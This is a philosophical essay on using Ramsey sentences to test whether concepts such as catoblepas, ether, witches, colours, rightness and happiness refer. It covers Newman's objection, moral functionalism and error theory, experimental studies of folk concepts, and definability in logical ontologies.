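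In the second experiment, people agreed more strongly that the word "catoblepas" refers to wildebeests than that catoblepas exist. In the third, they were more willing to accept "Catoblepas are wildebeests" than "Wildebeests are catoblepas". The fourth used a story that made the causal link to real animals more prominent, and participants tended to agree that catoblepas are wildebeests while denying that catoblepas exist. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon explain this by what the sentences presuppose. Someone who says "Catoblepas are wildebeests" takes for granted that there are catoblepas, so listeners choose the causal reading, on which catoblepas exist. "Catoblepas exist" doesn't presuppose this, so listeners are free to choose the descriptive reading.

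Devitt and Porter hoped that a better test would support the causal theory. They gave 80 people a version of the story in which medieval biologists observed real wildebeests and misdescribed them, then asked what textbooks on the history of science should say about catoblepas. They discarded 27 answers as unclear. Of the rest, 30 treated catoblepas as real animals and 23 implied that there were none, which is not significantly different from an even split.

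Devitt and Porter then asked other people to judge one statement each as true or false. In a group of 38, 34 people (89%) agreed that catoblepas were real animals that people in the Middle Ages had falsely described. But in a separate group of 40, 33 (about 83%) agreed that catoblepas did not really exist. Most participants in both groups were confident of their answers.

Another 62 people judged both statements, one after the other. Half seemed to contradict themselves, with 30 calling both statements true and one calling both false. One of them explained that the creature "as described" did not exist but was an actual animal. A further 40 people saw the two statements side by side and could choose either or both. Of these, 22 chose only the statement that catoblepas existed, 16 chose only the denial and two chose both.

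Devitt and Porter doubt that "catoblepas" has two meanings, because none of the participants' explanations showed awareness of both. They blame the experiments for using a word the participants didn't know, and suspect that fantastical stories also confuse people. They conclude that no single theory is likely to fit all natural kind terms, and that some probably refer by description, some by causal history and others by a mixture.

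A familiar word can cause similar trouble, at least in a strange story. Hansen reports a 1996 study by Braisby and colleagues, based on Putnam's idea that cats might turn out to be robots controlled from Mars. In one experiment, 31% of participants gave the same truth value to the statements that Tibby is a cat, though not a mammal, and that she is not a cat but a robot.

These results suggest that people's answers to Papineau's test may depend on how the auditor words the question. It would be safer to ask people separately whether they accept "There are none" and "They are not what we thought". If someone accepts both, the auditor shouldn't count the answers as support for either verdict.

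### Doing without the word

Sometimes we can avoid deciding whether an old word applies by using a Ramsey sentence in its place. *Ramsey Sentence Realism as an Answer to the Pessimistic Meta-Induction* (Newman, 2005) examines an attempt to defend scientific realism in this way. Scientific realists argue that science would be a miracle if its successful theories were not at least roughly true. The pessimistic meta-induction is the opposing argument that most successful past theories turned out to be false to some degree, so today's are probably false too. For example, Augustin Fresnel made correct predictions about light while believing it was a vibration in the ether, a medium that does not exist.

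In 2002 Pierre Cruse and David Papineau proposed that realists should believe only that a successful theory's Ramsey sentence is approximately true. The Ramsey sentence of Fresnel's theory doesn't contain the word "ether", so its truth doesn't depend on whether that word names anything. To accept the sentence is to believe that something has certain properties, and this was partly right. Something in light changes periodically at right angles to the direction of travel, and Fresnel's equations remained unchanged in James Clerk Maxwell's later theory.

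Newman objects that the O-terms in the Ramsey sentence still have to name something. Many of them come from earlier theories, so we need to know which of those theories we can trust. Cruse and Papineau wanted to avoid that problem. The word "approximately" also causes difficulties. If Fresnel's theory requires a mechanical medium, its exact Ramsey sentence is false, and somebody still has to judge what counts as near enough.

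An auditor can partly avoid that judgment by using several weaker Ramsey sentences. Papineau pointed out in 1996 that we can split a theory's claim this way and test each part against the evidence. For belief, one sentence might be that people have inner states that carry information and combine with other states to cause actions. A stronger one would add that each state can cause an action separately from the rest. If the connectionists are right, the weaker sentence could be true and the stronger one false. People could accept this and still disagree about whether to call the states beliefs.

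## When too many things fit the role

The physicist Max Born was the grandfather of the singer Olivia Newton-John. Ketland uses this fact in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II* to show how much information a Ramsey sentence can lose. If we replace "is the grandfather of" with a variable, we get "There is a relation that Max Born bears to Olivia Newton-John." Being born before her is such a relation, so the new sentence could be true even if the two were unrelated by family.

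Auditors usually worry that nothing will fit a role, but it is also a problem if almost anything fits, because a true Ramsey sentence is then no evidence that the concept is sound.

### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell held that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), which first explains what it means for two systems to have the same structure. Suppose we draw a dot for each person in a group and join two dots with a line whenever the two people know each other. The drawing has the same structure as the group, because we can pair people with dots so that two people are acquainted exactly when a line joins their dots. This doesn't require the dots to resemble people or the lines to resemble acquaintance.

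If Russell was right, all we can claim about the unperceived world is that some relation or other gives it a certain structure. But we can find such a relation in any collection with the right number of members.

Take a coin, a key, a cup and a spoon, and the claim "X holds of exactly two things". In standard logic, any set of objects can serve as the property X, however oddly assorted its members. Each of the four objects is either in a set or out of it, so there are 2⁴ = 16 sets. The number with exactly two members is

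4! / (2! × 2!) = 6

Six sets therefore fit the role, and the Ramsey sentence is true. But it is true of any collection with at least two members, whatever those members are, so we learn from it only that there are at least two.

Relations work the same way. Newman describes a society of four people in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, but the other two pairs are strangers. We can give the household objects this ring structure by listing the pairs coin and key, key and cup, cup and spoon, and spoon and coin. "Being one of the listed pairs" is then a relation of the required kind. We can do the same for any structure by pairing its members with the objects we have and copying the relations across.

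Ketland applies this to a theory of time on which moments, ordered by "before", form a continuous line like the real numbers. If we Ramsify both "moment" and "before", only the claim that *some* things stand in *some* relation with that pattern is left. This is true if the world contains at least as many things as there are real numbers, whether or not any of them has to do with time. Ketland quotes the philosopher Roy Cook's remark that Ramsification "reduces physics to counting".

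Russell accepted the objection. He wrote to Newman that his own statements about structure were "either false or trivial", and that he had never really meant that we know only structure. Demopoulos and Friedman reprint the letter at length in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*. Russell said he had always assumed that overlap in space and time, a relation we can perceive among our own perceptions, also connects them to events nobody perceives. In the terms of an audit, he was keeping this one relation as an O-term.

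### Two ways to spoil an audit

Keeping a few O-terms may not be enough. Suppose the people of a village believe that there is at least one witch among them, and that a villager is ill exactly when a witch has hexed them. The O-terms are "villager" and "ill", and the T-terms are "witch" and "hexed". The Ramsey sentence is

*There are a property and a relation such that at least one villager has the property, and a villager is ill exactly when somebody with the property bears the relation to them.*

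The property could be "is the baker", and the relation could be one that holds between the baker and each villager who is ill. The sentence is then true of any village with anybody in it, since any villager could take the baker's place. An auditor who requires at least one realizer will therefore report that witches exist. The claim that ghosts are spirits became trivial in the same way once "spirit" was replaced by a variable.

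Lewis's definition requires exactly one realizer, and this produces the opposite mistake. The witches could be just the baker, just the miller, or any other group of villagers. If there are 300 villagers, there are 2³⁰⁰ − 1 such groups, so by this definition "witch" names nothing. That verdict is right, but the auditor has reached it for the wrong reason. Another village might believe that its sick recover exactly when a nurse has treated them. If "nurse" and "treated" were both T-terms, the same argument would imply that "nurse" names nothing, even though the village has nurses.

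If a property fits a role stated only in logical words, we can prove that it is almost never the only one that fits. Take two objects, such as a coin and a spoon, and define a new property by swapping them, so that the coin has the new property if the spoon had the old one, the spoon has it if the coin had the old one, and nothing else changes. Logical words don't distinguish the coin from the spoon, so the new property fits the role too. A property can therefore be the only one that fits only if no swap changes it, which is true only of the property that everything has and the property that nothing has.

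Carnap met this difficulty in a 1928 book, long before his work on Ramsey sentences. He wanted to define every scientific concept by structure alone, starting from a single relation of remembered similarity between experiences. As Demopoulos and Friedman explain, the last step was to define that relation as the only one with its structure, but Carnap saw that other relations would always share it. He therefore admitted only "founded" relations, meaning natural ones that somebody could experience, and suggested that "founded" might count as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman call it absurd to think that this makes the definition purely logical.

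### What the modern proofs establish

Demopoulos and Friedman extended Newman's argument to theories that keep their observational words and replace only the theoretical ones with variables. They claimed that if such a theory is consistent and all its observational consequences are true, then its Ramsey sentence follows from set theory or second-order logic, as long as the world contains the right number of things. The theory's claims about unobservable things would then add only a claim about how many things there are.

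Their wording turned out to be slightly too strong. Ketland, in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, worked out a version that can be proved, using four assumptions:

- Objects divide into observable and unobservable ones.
- O-terms apply only to observable objects.
- Every other predicate becomes a variable, including those that relate observable objects to unobservable ones.
- The variables range over all sets and relations of the appropriate kind, however artificial.

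A *model* of a theory is a collection of objects, with properties and relations, of which the theory is true. Ketland proved that, under these assumptions, the Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model that contains as many unobservable objects as the world does and whose observable part has exactly the same structure as the observable part of the world.

If the Ramsey sentence is true, the world itself is such a model once we add relations that make the sentence true. For the converse, we pair the model's objects with the world's, matching the observable ones by their structure and the unobservable ones however we like. Then we copy the model's other relations across, as we did with the coin and the key. The theory was true of the model, and copying preserves the pattern, so the theory is true of the world with the copied relations.

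The difference from the original claim shows up only in infinite collections. Ketland's second paper mentions an example from the logician Johan van Benthem, retold here with an endless row of lamps numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. A theory describes the order of the lamps correctly and adds that some lamp is blessed, that lamp 0 is not, and that if a lamp is not blessed, neither is the next. No set of lamps in the row fits "blessed", because the last two claims rule out every lamp in turn, so the Ramsey sentence is false. Yet everything the theory implies in first-order logic about the order of the lamps is true, because that logic cannot exclude a longer row with extra lamps beyond all the numbered ones, and the extra lamps could be the blessed ones.

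For an auditor, the assumption about O-terms matters more than the infinite case. Ketland's example is "part of". A thumb is part of a hand, blood cells are part of the thumb, and molecules are part of the blood cells. We seem to understand the same word each time, but under the second assumption we would have to split it into three predicates and turn two into variables. Cruse (2005), in *Ramsey Sentences, Structural Realism and Trivial Realization*, denies that believing only a theory's Ramsey sentence means giving up claims about unobservable things. He argues, in part, that words like "part of" should stay in the sentence even when they relate observable objects to unobservable ones.

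Ketland replied that this achieves little, because any claim a theory makes purely in T-predicates still reduces to a claim about how many things there are. But he also proved that if O-terms may apply to anything, the Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model that matches the *whole* world in every respect that O-terms can describe, including facts about molecules.

This version suits an audit best, since Lewis's O-terms include any word already understood. If "was once a living person" stays among the O-terms, no stair can satisfy it, however freely we choose our sets. Under this version, the objection removes only the commitments that the platitudes express by relating one T-term to another.

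### Lists, alphabets and natural properties

We could reject the baker's relation to the sick as not real because we made it up by listing pairs, but trivial relations that are not lists would still fit. Newman anticipated this objection. He imagined four events named *a*, α, β and γ, and a structure in which the first is related to each of the other three and no other pairs are related. The trivial relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" has exactly this structure. We might then admit only *important* relations, but Newman saw no way to compare the importance of relations when all we know about them is which things they relate.

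Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, defends a restriction much like the one Newman rejected. Hilary Putnam had argued that a theory that passes every test we could apply can't be false, because some way of assigning things to its words will always make it true. Lewis credits Newman with anticipating this argument. He thinks a detective can harmlessly introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" into a language whose other words already refer to things. In his view, this way of introducing words is disastrous only if we try to fix the reference of all our words at once by requiring that everything we believe come out true.

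Lewis concluded that what words refer to depends partly on the world itself. Most sets of things are arbitrary, but a few follow real similarities and differences in nature, and these are better candidates. He treated naturalness as a matter of degree. From most to least natural, the classes of silver things, metal things, green things and "grue" things form a ranking, where "grue" things are roughly those that are green if examined before a certain date and otherwise blue. The best interpretation balances how natural the candidates are against how well they fit the role.

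Putnam had already dismissed any such restriction as "just more theory". If we add "our words refer to natural properties" to our beliefs, we can reinterpret the word "natural" along with the rest. Lewis replied that the candidates must actually *be* natural, whatever anybody says about them, so adding a sentence about the restriction is not enough. An auditor can apply this by restricting the variables to natural properties, so that the Ramsey sentence begins "There is a natural property such that".

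This rules out the baker, whose relation to the sick is very unnatural, but it does not guarantee a single realizer. Leuenberger (2010), in *Humility and Constraints on O-Language*, notes that Lewis in effect conceded this in a later paper. If mass occurred wherever charge actually does, and charge wherever mass actually does, each would play the other's role, and both are as natural as properties get. Lewis inferred that we can't know which of them plays which role. Leuenberger objects that the argument relies on the undefended and implausible premise that O-terms can never distinguish two worlds with the same fundamental pattern. So here, too, a great deal depends on what the O-terms can express.

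### Whether "natural" brings the theory back

We still need to know which properties are natural. Demopoulos and Friedman argue that it is circular to define them as the ones that figure in the laws of nature, because we are supposed to learn the laws from the theory under discussion. Ketland thinks that escaping the objection requires assuming from the start that nature is divided into kinds, and leaving "natural relation" unexplained.

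How risky this restriction is for an audit depends on the concept. The villagers' concept of a witch does not depend on any particular list of natural properties, so an auditor can borrow the list from biology without assuming anything about witches. But a chemist of 1800 would have put the heat fluid on the list, and the programmers of the diamond machine would have included indivisible atoms. If they had used their own lists to audit "heat" or "diamond", they would have accepted the assumption they needed to question. An auditor of a concept from basic physics should therefore try several lists, including ones that leave out the doubtful kind.

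A strict restriction would also rule out concepts that aren't meant to pick out natural kinds. Weeds, for example, are plants that grow where a gardener doesn't want them, and they have little else in common. Lewis's degrees of naturalness help here, since a very good fit can make up for an unnatural class.

### Causes and necessities

Papineau also excludes gerrymandered candidates, but he adds that the O-terms should include words for the links between things, such as "causes", "physically necessitates" and "is probabilistically correlated with". If we use only "all" and "some" to connect a T-term to what we can observe, unintended candidates will always fit the role.

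Suppose we change the witch theory to "A villager is ill exactly when something a witch did caused the illness", and keep "caused" as an O-term. The baker no longer fits unless the baker's actions made all the sick villagers ill. The theory has a serious commitment again, because if even one person fell ill from well water that nobody had tampered with, no group of villagers fits and the Ramsey sentence is false.

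However, if one group fits the role, the same group plus a harmless villager will still fit, so we would need more platitudes to say who is *not* a witch. We also cannot use the safeguard when examining the concept of cause, which Canberra planners have tried to analyse. Newman had already seen that a causal word helps only if we understand it independently. If "causally connected" is just a name for whatever relation gives the world its structure, too many things will fit the role again.

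Other philosophers have tried modal conditions, which concern what must or could happen as well as what does. According to Ketland, who is not convinced, Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi proposed in 2006 to add modal relations among the theoretical properties. A simple modal condition would be that, *necessarily*, a villager is ill exactly when a witch has hexed them. This excludes the list of pairs, because if one more villager had fallen ill, that person would not have been on the list. But we can replace the list with the description "the first is the baker and the second is ill". In every possible situation that includes the baker, this relation holds between the baker and everyone who is ill. To exclude it, we have to add the causal condition that hexing *makes* people ill.

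Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, reports a common complaint that such replies "give up the spirit" of structural realism, the view that science tells us only about the structure of the unobservable world. This complaint doesn't matter for an audit, which doesn't require that we know only structure. Papineau's reply is the easiest of the three to use because it requires a word that most people already understand, while Lewis's requires a list of natural properties that may be as doubtful as the concept being audited.

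### Red and yellow

Some roles have several realizers even though none of the candidates is contrived. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith illustrated this "permutation problem" with colour words, mainly to warn about moral terms.

Suppose we collect platitudes about six colours. Red things look red to normal people in ordinary light, and the same goes for the other colours. Red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple also form a circle in which each is more similar to its two neighbours than to the rest. If we replace only "is red" with a variable, the role still includes looking red and being similar to orange, so it singles out redness.

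But "orange" and "looks red" need explaining as much as "red" does. Once we replace all the colour words together, including those for how things look, we are left with something like this:

*There are six properties and six ways of looking. Things with each property look the corresponding way to normal people in ordinary light. The properties form a circle in which each is more similar to its neighbours than to the rest.*

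Red now has the same role as yellow. We can start the circle at any of the six colours and go round it in either direction, which gives 6 × 2 = 12 ways to match the colours to the variables. By Lewis's rule, none of the six words names anything. Restricting the variables to natural properties does not help, because yellow is no less natural than red. The word "causes" does not help either, because each colour causes its own way of looking.

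One remedy is to look for platitudes that are not symmetrical. Vivid yellow is lighter than the other vivid colours. If "lighter" is an O-term, this fixes the place of yellow and leaves two ways to match the rest, one for each direction round the circle. A second difference, between the two sides of the circle, would rule out one of these. But this remedy works only if the colours happen to be irregular in this way, and a person can understand "red" without having noticed the irregularity.

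A more direct reply adds platitudes that link colours to particular samples, such as "Blood and ripe tomatoes are red" and "Ripe lemons are yellow." We understand the words for these samples without any colour vocabulary, and only one of the twelve matchings makes the platitudes true. Lewis's account of reference permits them because he allowed a description to mention the speaker's surroundings, as in "Water is abundant on this planet."

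Defining red as the colour of ripe tomatoes has two problems. Tomatoes could have been blue, and someone who has never seen a tomato can know what red is. We can solve the first problem by defining red as the colour that ripe tomatoes *actually* have. If all tomatoes turned blue tomorrow, "red" would still name the colour they have today. The second is harder, because no single sample seems essential. We could use a cluster of samples without requiring any one of them, but then two people who learned the word from different things may have no sample in common.

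The other option is to link the words to experiences, and define red as the property that makes things look *this* way, said while looking at something red. This definition doesn't mention tomatoes, but it makes "looks this way" an O-term. We can then distinguish red from yellow only by taking the difference between the two experiences for granted, and the audit can't reveal any assumption hidden in our idea of how red looks.

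## Concepts used as goals

A chemist who stops believing in caloric only has to describe heat differently, but a person who stops believing in something they were trying to please also has to decide what to do instead. They can use an audit to find out which of their beliefs failed, but they may still not know what to want now.

### The ancestors' spirits

AI alignment researchers discussed a case of this kind online. They imagined a person who justifies almost everything they do as a way of making their ancestors happy, and who believes that the ancestors are still around to be happy or sad. Suppose Tomas is such a person. He tends the family graves, lives near his relatives and refuses to speak to a neighbour whose father once cheated his grandfather. An auditor might collect four platitudes about the spirits he wants to please:

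1. They were once living members of his family.
2. In life, they wanted their descendants to tend the graves and stay together.
3. The family owes them gratitude.
4. They still exist, and what the family does makes them happy or sad.

If nothing of a person survives death, the fourth claim is false. Tomas's dead relatives fit the other three, which is enough for the word "ancestor" to apply to them. But few people would call something a spirit if it no longer existed, so there are no spirits for Tomas to keep happy.

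The remaining claims suggest several things he might want instead. They would lead him to different choices if, for example, someone offered him a job abroad.

| What Tomas might want now | What he keeps from the old goal | What he does about the job |
|---|---|---|
| To honour the dead | Gratitude, and respect for their wishes | Takes it if somebody will look after the graves |
| To be loyal to his living family | The wish that the family stay together | Turns it down, but may neglect the graves |
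| Nothing in place of the old goal | Nothing | Takes it if he likes the work |

Yablo's logical subtraction gives some support to the first option. If we subtract the assumption that spirits exist from "My grandmother's spirit is pleased with her grave", we are arguably left with the claim that the grave is as she wanted it. This can be true whether or not she survived death, so more is left of the goal than of the claim that there is a ghost on the stairs. But Tomas may find that he cared about his grandmother's wishes only because he thought she would mind.

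He could also keep the old goal in a conditional form, so that he wants the spirits to be happy if there are any. Discovering that there are none doesn't affect this goal, but the goal no longer gives him anything to do. Or he could keep most of his old values and give up those that the belief had distorted, perhaps by making peace with the neighbour.

For each platitude, an auditor normally asks whether the word would still apply if the claim were false. When the concept is a goal, the auditor also has to ask whether the person would still want the thing. The two answers can differ, because survival after death may be essential to the word "spirit" while Tomas visits the graves mainly out of gratitude, which he may not know until he has thought about it. One participant in the discussion proposed that an AI system should adjust people's concepts in ways they would endorse on reflection,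 and June Ku's goal function for AI also relies on idealized reflection. We cannot use Ramsification or a search for realizers to find out in advance what Tomas would endorse.

### The role of "right"

To find out what Tomas *should* want, we could try auditing moral words. In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit (2023) defend a theory on which moral words get their meanings from their roles in "folk morality", the network of everyday beliefs about right and wrong. As with pain, some of these beliefs are input clauses, such as the beliefs that killing is typically wrong and that inflicting suffering is bad. Others are output clauses, such as the belief that people who think they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians. Jackson and Pettit add *internal role clauses*, which connect moral terms to one another. One candidate is that the best available option is always permissible.

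Jackson and Pettit argue that moral philosophers already test their theories against all three kinds of clause. Classic utilitarianism is the theory that we ought to do whatever produces the most happiness. Critics object that it would sometimes permit punishing an innocent person, which conflicts with an input clause. They also object that people may sometimes do less than the best when the best is very demanding, which relates to an internal role clause. Others say nobody could live by a theory that gives no special weight to their own concerns, which relates to an output clause.

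Everyday moral beliefs contain mistakes and contradictions, so the postulate has to come from *mature* folk morality, the theory that people would reach after enough reflection. We then replace all the moral terms with variables at once. If x₁ replaces "rightness" and the other variables replace the remaining moral terms, the definition is

y is right if and only if ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ (T(x₁, …, xₙ, o) and y has x₁)

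In words, an act is right if it has the property that fills the "rightness" place in mature folk morality. The right-hand side contains no moral terms, so the definition explains why two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way.

Neuroscientists could look for whatever fills the pain role, but experiments won't settle what fills the role of "right". According to Jackson and Pettit, utilitarianism would be vindicated if utilitarians answered every objection and careful reflection convinced us that their theory fits all three kinds of clause. Rightness would then be the property of maximizing expected happiness. Most of the work would come before Ramsification, in deciding which clauses to keep. Tomas, for example, would have to decide whether "We owe something to the dead" belongs in his mature morality.

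A common objection is that the meaning of "wrong" stays the same while people argue about which acts are wrong. Jackson and Pettit reply by asking what else could give the word its meaning. Intending to mean what other people mean is not enough, because a person can have that intention and fail.

### Swapping right and wrong

The permutation problem, which made "red" and "yellow" interchangeable, can also arise for moral terms. Suppose folk morality consisted only of three internal role clauses:

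- No act is both right and wrong.
- An option that is better than all the others is right.
- An option that is worse than all the others is wrong.

Swapping "right" with "wrong" and "better" with "worse" gives the same three clauses. So once variables replace the moral terms, wrongness fits the role of rightness as well as rightness does. "Right" would then name nothing under Lewis's rule for ties. Under Jackson and Pettit's definition, every wrong act would count as right, because the definition requires only that *some* suitable set of properties fit.

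Input clauses break the symmetry, as the clause about ripe tomatoes did for colours. "Inflicting suffering is bad" distinguishes "bad" from "good" because we understand "suffering" without any moral vocabulary. But someone who thinks that suffering is good for people can still understand the word "bad", so no single input clause seems essential. Output clauses avoid this difficulty because people are generally more inclined to do what they believe is right than what they believe is wrong, whichever acts those are.

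These clauses distinguish right from wrong, but they may not single out one property when two apply to nearly the same acts. For example, maximizing happiness and following certain duties could both fit most of what people believe about rightness.

### Moral Twin Earth

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment about two communities whose moral words are connected to different properties. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) describes the experiment's original target as naturalism about ethics, the view that moral properties are natural properties. Naturalists need to explain how moral words refer to these properties. One proposal is that "right" refers to whatever property causally regulates our practices of praise and blame.

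Suppose on Earth this property is maximizing happiness. The people of Moral Twin Earth also use "right" to praise acts and decide what to do, but a different property regulates their practices, such as conforming to certain duties whatever the consequences. An Earthling says it is right to break a promise when this makes more people happy, and a Twin Earthling says it isn't. On the naturalist's proposal, both claims can be true because they are about different properties, so the two speakers don't really disagree.

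Most philosophers accept this kind of result for "water". If a visitor from Putnam's Twin Earth says that water isn't H₂O, the visitor is talking about XYZ and doesn't disagree with us. But the two speakers in the moral case do seem to disagree, so Horgan and Timmons conclude that the naturalist's account is wrong.

*Moral Kombat* presents the argument in a general form that applies whenever local facts about a community determine what its moral words mean. Freiman's *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* includes moral functionalism among the theories the argument threatens. The problem arises for Jackson and Pettit if Earth and Moral Twin Earth would still have different input clauses after full reflection, because "right" could then name a different property on each planet.

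Some defenders of naturalism accept this consequence. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) reports that several critics recommend accepting that the speakers don't disagree, even though they seem to. Jorn Sonderholm tried to discredit the intuitions in 2013, and Horgan and Timmons defended them in reply in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

Jackson and Pettit accept that some moral disagreements might be merely verbal. They hope that reflection will lead people to a single mature morality, but admit that it may lead to several. These could still be similar enough for people to disagree genuinely about many questions. They add that every theory of moral language has to leave open whether two people mean the same thing by "right". This is a fair reply to the charge that functionalism has a special problem, but it doesn't explain why the Earthling and the Twin Earthling seem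 to disagree.

Part of the explanation may be that people can be in conflict without contradicting each other. If the two had to run a hospital together, they would still have to choose between keeping a promise and making more people happy. An audit could correctly identify what each of them refers to by "right" without bringing them any closer to a decision.

### Joyce's non-negotiable claims

So far we have assumed that something fits the role of "right". Joyce (2001), in *The Myth of Morality*, argues that nothing does. He introduces this view, moral error theory, with the Polynesian concept of *tapu*. European explorers found that islanders considered some things and actions forbidden because of a kind of pollution. The islanders believed this pollution could pass from objects to people by contact, and that they could remove it with rituals that usually involved washing.

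Joyce thinks that "tapu" cannot be translated as "morally forbidden", because the islanders who used the word believed in supernatural pollution. An explorer could have used that translation if the islanders had only held different views about which acts were forbidden. Because there is no supernatural pollution, nothing is tapu, although the islanders agreed about how to apply the word and used it every day without trouble.

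Joyce calls a claim *non-negotiable* if giving it up would mean talking about something else. To test for this, we imagine a community with a word much like ours, whose speakers reject one of the claims we make with it. If we would then refuse to translate their word as ours, the claim is non-negotiable. Sometimes no single claim is non-negotiable, but we would refuse the translation if the speakers rejected several. Joyce doesn't offer this test as a practical way to settle cases. He connects the method to Ramsey sentences and allows for near fits by weighing the claims before constructing the sentence.

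For morality, the non-negotiable claim is that moral requirements give people *categorical* reasons, which apply to them whatever they want. If stealing is wrong, a thief has a reason not to steal even if stealing would serve all the thief's desires and interests. Later chapters of *The Myth of Morality* argue that every reason for action depends on the agent's interests and desires. If this is correct, there are no categorical reasons, and nothing is morally right or wrong.

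Moral functionalists can accept this argument, since they define what would make an act right without guaranteeing that any act is right. Jackson and Pettit nevertheless think that some properties come near enough to filling the moral roles. If necessary, they would relax the definition of "right", as physicists did with "atom". They also argue that moral language is so useful for settling conflicts that its terms are unlikely to refer to nothing.

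The argument from usefulness is weaker than the comparison with atoms. Joyce accepts that tapu talk may have been useful to the islanders. If their rules had also prevented disease, the same argument would give us a reason to say that some things really were tapu. Joyce now recommends keeping morality as a useful fiction. Morris (2025), in a review of Joyce's *Morality*, doubts that a fiction would motivate people as strongly as belief, and objects that Joyce assumes, without enough evidence, that morality does more good than harm.

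The outcome also depends on where we search for a realizer. In *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*, Jaquet (2025) objects that one of Joyce's recent arguments presupposes that the world contains only physical facts. If moral facts are not physical, an auditor who searches only among physical facts will miss them.

Even if Joyce is correct that there are no categorical reasons, "wrong" may still apply to something, because people may not treat the claim that wrongness gives such reasons as essential to the concept. Suppose a community uses a word much like "wrong" but holds that a thief with no relevant desires has no reason to stop stealing. Some of us would translate the word as "wrong" and others would refuse. On Papineau's account of borderline claims, it might then be indeterminate whether anything is wrong.

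### The cheerful poisoner

Happiness is a more common goal than pleasing spirits, and it seems much easier to define without moral terms. Psychologists generally define it as having many pleasant emotions, few unpleasant ones and high satisfaction with life. In *True Happiness*, Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues used a series of experiments to test whether the ordinary concept also includes a moral claim.

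In the first, they recruited nearly 600 people, including researchers who study happiness. Participants read about characters who had all three features but led morally good or bad lives. In one story, a nurse called Sarah either gives sick children vitamins or poisons them. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the character was happy. Among those who read only one version of a story, the average rating was 6.34 for good characters and 5.44 for bad ones. Among those who read both versions, the averages were 6.48 and 5.63. Expertise made no detectable difference.

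Phillips and colleagues tested whether people rate bad characters as less happy just because they dislike saying anything nice about them. They showed 125 people a short lecture on research linking happiness to either good or bad traits. The lecture on bad traits made people value happiness less, but it didn't significantly change the effect of a character's morality on their ratings. In another experiment, 201 people read about either a shallow liar or a violent white supremacist, and they rated the white supremacist as happier (5.74 against 5.23). This is hard to explain by dislike, but it also shows that people don't simply subtract happiness for every bad deed.

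Next, 203 people judged either whether a character "is happy" or whether they "feel good". Immorality lowered the average rating for "is happy" from 6.59 to 5.87, but barely changed the rating for "feels good", from 6.60 to 6.57. A similar experiment, in which people chose a face to show how the character felt, gave broadly the same result.

The last experiment resembles Ramsey's difference test, because it asks what a claim adds once we already know the rest. Phillips and colleagues gave 400 people stories about lives that were good or bad either morally or in other ways, such as wealth and comfort. Only some of the stories described the character's feelings. The average happiness ratings were:

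| Type of difference | Were positive feelings described? | Good life | Bad life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | No | 4.65 | 2.20 |
| Moral | Yes | 6.29 | 4.93 |
| Other | No | 5.76 | 2.57 |
| Other | Yes | 6.49 | 6.20 |

Once people knew that a character felt good, the character's poverty made no significant difference to the ratings, but immorality still did. Phillips and colleagues conclude that moral value is one of the criteria for applying the ordinary concept of happiness. Phillips, Nyholm and Liao had earlier proposed, in *The Good in Happiness*, that happiness consists in having positive psychological states when one *ought* to have them. If so, an auditor who Ramsifies "happy" would also have to deal with "ought".

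Participants differed widely in ways the averages don't show. In a draft called *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, Kneer and Haybron (2023) reanalysed the answers of those who had read both versions of a story in the first experiment, and found that 67% rated the good and bad characters the same. Even the bad characters' average rating was well above the middle of the scale, so participants generally considered them happy. Many who rated them lower explained that such a person must be mentally ill, deceiving themselves or addicted to alcohol. These participants may have been using a purely psychological concept of happiness and refusing to believe the story.

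In support of this explanation, an article for the Cognitive Science Society reports experiments suggesting that people think immorality disturbs a person's inner harmony. Asking whether a character "feels good" might not detect this, since someone can feel good and still be deeply troubled.

Kneer and Haybron therefore wrote stories about wrongdoing that the character's society accepted. In one, a slaveholder and a doctor in the American South of the early 1800s are equally cheerful, untroubled and satisfied with life. The 164 participants read either this story or a similar one about a warrior and a trader. About four in five rated the two characters equally happy. When asked directly, a similar share said that they use "happy" only for a positive state of mind.

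These results support a purely descriptive definition of happiness for most people, although a substantial minority may use the word differently. Phillips and colleagues themselves advise psychologists to keep their definition, because a technical term doesn't have to match the everyday one. Using the definition as a goal is riskier. In *The Folk Concept of the Good Life*, Kneer and Haybron later asked 283 people about similar characters. About three-quarters rated the good and bad characters equally happy, but a large majority said the bad ones led less good lives. Parents who say they just want their child to be happy might therefore agree that a cheerful slaveholder is happy, but still not want their child to become one.

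## Automating the method for theories written in logic

Some computer systems store knowledge as sentences of logic. SNOMED CT, a large medical vocabulary, relates its terms by axioms such as "every case of X is a case of Y". Computer scientists call such a set of axioms an ontology, a narrower use of the word than de Blanc's. If an agent stored its beliefs this way, a program could do part of the audit. It could test whether the O-terms fix what a concept applies to, and could often work out what the theory claims without a given term.

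### Testing whether the O-terms fix a concept

*Interpolation in First-Order Logic* (ten Cate and Comer, 2025) gives an example with the terms "taller than" and "tallest". The axioms are that "taller than" puts everyone in a single order, that somebody is tallest, and that nobody is taller than a tallest person. Together, they imply that a person is tallest if and only if nobody is taller, which defines "tallest" in terms of "taller than".

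A method named after the mathematician Alessandro Padoa shows that the reverse is impossible, because "taller than" can't be defined using only "tallest". Suppose there are three people, Ann, Ben and Cat. In one model of the axioms, Ann is taller than Ben, who is taller than Cat. In another, Ann is taller than Cat, who is taller than Ben. Ann is tallest in both, but Ben is taller than Cat only in the first. A definition of "taller than" that used only "tallest" would have to give the same result in both models, so there is no such definition.

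The ghost theory fails the same test. If a stair and a tap are the only noisy things in the house, "ghost" can apply to just the stair in one model and just the tap in another. The theory would pass if we added the axiom that everything noisy in the house is a ghost, because a ghost would then be, by definition, a noisy thing in the house.

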